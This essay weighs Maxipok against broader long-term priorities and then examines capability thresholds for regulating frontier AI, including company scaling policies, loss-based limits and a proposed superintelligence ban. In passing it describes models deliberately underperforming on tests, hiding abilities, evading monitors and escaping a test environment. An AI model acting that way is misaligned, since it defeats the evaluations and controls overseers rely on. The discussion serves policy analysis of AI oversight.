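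*Beyond Maxipok* gives a reason to believe something like this. To come close to the best future, a civilisation has to get many decisions right, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Suppose there are 20 independent decisions and a single mistake destroys nearly all the value. A civilisation that decides by tossing a coin gets them all right about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each decision right 99% of the time succeeds 82% of the time. Great futures would therefore come almost entirely from good decision-making. But if each mistake removed only 5% of the remaining value, a civilisation that made ten would keep about 60%, and many futures would fall between the two extremes. The weaker Dichotomy holds only if mistakes are both very damaging and hard to correct.

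If possible futures are either very good or nearly worthless, Maxipok is a good guide most of the time. Suppose nine in ten lasting mistakes would each destroy 95% of the future's value and the rest would each destroy 5%. The severe mistakes then account for more than 99% of the expected loss. But preventing a severe mistake is worth only 19 times as much as preventing a mild one, so the mild one should come first if it is more than 19 times easier to prevent.

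MacAskill and Assadi show that such opportunities are possible. Cotton-Barratt objects that they don't show that people who look for these opportunities would do better than people who follow Maxipok. That is a fair criticism. Evidence is unlikely to settle the question soon, because nobody can observe a sample of long-term futures to see whether they cluster.

The weaker version also depends on where the cut-off is set. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys possible definitions of existential catastrophe and favours one based on losing a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves accepts that the cut-off for how large a fraction counts is vague or arbitrary, and says that 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

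The choice of cut-off hardly matters if few futures lie between very good and nearly worthless, but if many do, Maxipok has strange implications near the cut-off. If the cut-off is a 90% loss of value, replacing a 10% chance of extinction with a certain loss of 89% would count as an improvement, even though the expected value of the future would fall from 0.9 to 0.11.

### How far priorities change

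Under the strict Dichotomy, a planner should support whatever most reduces the chance of existential catastrophe, such as work to prevent an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic. Better institutions would matter only insofar as they reduced that chance.

The weaker version still gives priority to reducing existential risk, and counts a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe if it destroys most of the future's value. *Beyond Maxipok* adds a second goal it calls good reflective governance, which means leaving the future to a decision-making process good enough to keep improving itself and eventually reach a great outcome.

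The second goal can matter as much as the first. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe in the foreseeable future, and a world that avoids it has an even chance of becoming great (worth 1) or merely fine (worth 0.05). Cutting the risk to 10% adds about 0.05 to the expected value. Raising the chance that a surviving world becomes great from 50% to 60%, while leaving the risk at 20%, adds about 0.08. *Beyond Maxipok* advises against trying to set up a particular process yet, because a flawed one might become permanent. It recommends encouraging truth-seeking and cooperation, and studying what good reflective governance would require.

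If Dichotomy is false, the list of priorities is much longer. MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The world government in their example changes it by about 4%. Other candidates are the rights of digital beings, the division of resources in space, and the institutions that govern AGI. Governments could require major treaties to come up for renewal, or temporarily ban claims on resources beyond Earth. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, calls the change in priorities "a reasonably big deal" but says that reducing existential risk is still as valuable in absolute terms.

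Preventing an AI takeover is a high priority on all three views. The views differ more over what to do about an AI that stays under human control. On the strict view, who controls the AI matters only if it affects the chance of catastrophe. Without Dichotomy, sharing control among several countries could be worth a great deal even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same.

Another commenter on the forum pointed out that rival powers can coordinate around Maxipok more easily. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last.

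## Where rules need a line

Governments that can't agree on what a good future looks like may still agree on a line that no AI developer should cross. A system just over the line may be barely more dangerous than one just under it. The rule still needs two categories, because a company either releases a model or doesn't, and a law either permits a system or forbids it.

The chance of a crash rises smoothly with each drink, so the legal alcohol limit for drivers is a decision threshold that doesn't mark a tipping point. But a law against driving "after drinking too much" would leave every driver and court to decide how much is too much. With a numerical limit, drivers know what is legal, and police can check it at the roadside with a breathalyzer.

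A numerical limit matters even more between rivals. Suppose two AI companies promise to stop when their models become too dangerous. If one continues, the other can't tell whether its rival has broken the promise or read the evidence differently. If both have promised to stop at 100 points on the same test, anyone who sees the score can spot a breach. The limit can make breaches visible even if it is set somewhat too high or too low.

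### Errors near the line

Suppose the limit is 100 points and the test's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of a system's scores fall within 10 points of its true level. A safe system whose true level is 90 will score above 100 about 16% of the time and be held back. A dangerous system at 110 will score below 100 equally often and be released.

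A regulator can add a safety margin by acting before the score reaches the limit. In this table, danger still begins at 100, but the regulator stops any system that scores above a cutoff of 100, 90 or 80.

| Stop above | True level 80: false alarm | True level 90: false alarm | True level 110: missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 16% | 16% |
| 90 | 16% | 50% | 2% |
| 80 | 50% | 84% | 0.1% |

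The right margin depends on how bad each error is. If half of all systems are at 90 and half at 110, a 10-point margin is better than none when a missed danger is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 20-point margin is better still when it is more than 16 times as bad. Police in England and Wales put their margin on the other side of the limit. The limit for drivers is 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath, but police don't normally prosecute a reading below 40, because they would rather let off a few guilty drivers than convict an innocent one. When an AI might kill millions of people, it is better to flag a few safe systems than to miss a dangerous one.

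More testing reduces both kinds of error. The average of four independent tests has a standard error of 5, so a system at 90 scores above the limit only 2% of the time. Averaging doesn't help if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, since all four scores will be too low. Repeated testing also makes cheating easier. A developer whose system is at 110 can run the test five times, report only the lowest score, and come in under the limit 58% of the time.

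The margin also has to be wider than the change between one test and the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. If a new model can score 30 points higher than the last one, a 20-point margin may give no warning.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It specified the safeguards each level of capability would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

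The best-known use of a threshold came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force let the company keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. The relevant threshold was significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with only basic technical training. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed it, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The stricter safeguards included tighter protection against theft of the model and filters that block help with such weapons.

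OpenAI did something similar two months later. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework had two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

In both cases the company acted because it was unsure, as a safety margin requires. But a false alarm would also have done little harm, because the products stayed on sale and users lost only some answers. If acting had meant a year without a new model, the company would have had a strong reason to decide that the model was "sufficiently far away", a phrase that has no numerical threshold.

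Anthropic's threshold for AI research has been harder to apply. It concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card describes a single model and the statement to investors describes the direction of the company's research.

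METR's 95% interval for the speed-up in Anthropic's progress was 1.5 to 2.8, so those scores could not show whether the company was above or below the line at 2. Deciding by forecast was a reasonable response, and it works like a safety margin in time. Anthropic's earlier statement, in August, that the factor was "not yet" 2 left no such margin.

Both companies have since changed their frameworks. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which dropped its promise to stop unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. GovAI considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, mostly covers recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with outside review. It now covers the safety levels only in an appendix of notes. By August, Anthropic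 had also updated its thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. New evidence can justify such changes, but rivals get little assurance from a line that a company can move.

In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the newer arrangements, which include safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Both reviews are tied to events, so nobody has to estimate whether a model has reached the line. The earlier review is important because Anthropic judges in its risk report that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through outside use. A rule that applied only at public release would miss much of that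 risk.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed capability limits for every leading developer. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes two principles. First, developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Second, a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

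Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, it gives a probability *p* to the word fragment that actually comes next. Averaging over many fragments gives

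loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss means better predictions, so a limit on ability is a minimum loss. OpenAI runs the test on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct fragment. At about 0.76, or 47%, models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki places the next group of new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, and thinks advances in AI training could come as early as 2027.

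Loss has advantages as the basis for a rule. Developers can measure it before the later training that turns a model into a capable agent, while there is still time to stop. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

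In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so a margin that looked generous in 2025 could now run out before a committee finishes discussing it.

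The apparent acceleration may partly be a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects such an error and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. He also notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously.

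A more basic difficulty is that OpenAI wants to limit ability relative to people, and loss doesn't measure that. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models, which were far from superintelligent, predicted the next fragment of text better than people did. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A committee that set the limit at a loss of 0.65 would know how well the model predicted code, but would have to guess what else the model could do.

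### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks to using it to set a limit. The most important is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

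| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year and a half of progress at the rate Anthropic's models improved earlier, yet the loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, though their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities but not the maximum that a safety limit needs.

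A limit on pretraining could also make development more dangerous. Kaplan expects companies would respond with more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the wait to develop better training methods, and then advance faster when the limit was raised.

The companies' curves also can't be compared directly, because each company tests on its own code and in its own units. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the file into 200 fragments and the other into 250, their average losses per fragment are 1.0 and 0.8. An independent body could solve this by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character, though that would not address reinforcement learning.

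Kaplan's figures are decisive against a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki says he proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two men are closer than their exchange suggests. Kaplan wants to combine a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more closely related to the danger than loss is, but harder to measure precisely. A one-point rise in the capability score does not represent the same gain in capability at every level, and after eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the research speed-up.

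Kaplan also proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies. They would be needed because outsiders cannot otherwise test unreleased models. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's own charts include three such models, and the one from November scored well above Fable 5.2.

### The superintelligence bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

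A ban on superintelligence alone might take effect only after someone had built it. The precursor traits therefore act as a safety margin, but they also cause false alarms. Critics make that charge in the title of a *Reason* article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). If they are right, the bill is a poor way to forbid only future systems, but whether it is a bad law depends on how dangerous present systems are. Someone who shares Christiano's estimate of a takeover risk near 10% within a year may want the law to cover present systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor would see a large loss with little benefit.

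A list of traits also hides questions of degree. Suppose a law banned any system "able to improve AI systems". The ban could cover both a chatbot that fixes one error in a training program and a machine that designs its successor unaided. To separate them, legislators would have to say how much improvement counts, and courts would need a way to measure it.

In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. This ban comes closer to targeting the mechanism that could leave people with no time to react. But AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, so the narrower ban would also need a numerical threshold. No company will dismiss its technical staff to run Cotra's test of full automation for a regulator, so regulators would have to rely on indirect evidence.

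### Which lines follow the danger

Computing power is the easiest quantity to check. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could track the scarce chips and energy that large training runs needed, and roughly predict the resulting abilities. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A line at 10²⁶ is now based more on ease of measurement than on a model's abilities.

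Loss is a better guide to ability than computing power, but it would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. Either measure could still help decide which models to examine more closely. If a loose limit flags a harmless model, the developer loses only the time it takes to test it, but the same mistake would do much more harm if crossing the limit meant a ban.

Tests of particular dangers are the best basis for stopping a release because they bear directly on how people could be harmed. For example, they can check whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen or evade its monitors. These tests have large errors, and a model may hide its abilities from them. The rule behind the ASL-3 decision deals with this sensibly by requiring the developer to show that a model is well below the threshold. The rule would be stronger if someone other than the developer judged the evidence.

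Even a perfect test of ability would not measure the whole risk. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends heavily on how developers train, test and protect their systems. A model that thieves can easily copy is more dangerous than a well-protected one with the same score. OpenAI's second principle reflects this by making the right to pass a limit depend on safeguards.

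Some useful lines don't depend on a score. Faisal reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. An inspector with access to company records could easily check that they had waited. The number of days would be somewhat arbitrary, but the delay would leave time to find dangerous behaviour before the model helps to build its successor.

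Incidents can also trigger a rule. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. An escape is direct evidence of danger, but a rule triggered by one takes effect only after something has gone wrong. Such a rule also needs a severity threshold to separate serious escapes from trivial ones. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. A company that stopped all work for two weeks after each of 80 incidents would be idle for about three years.
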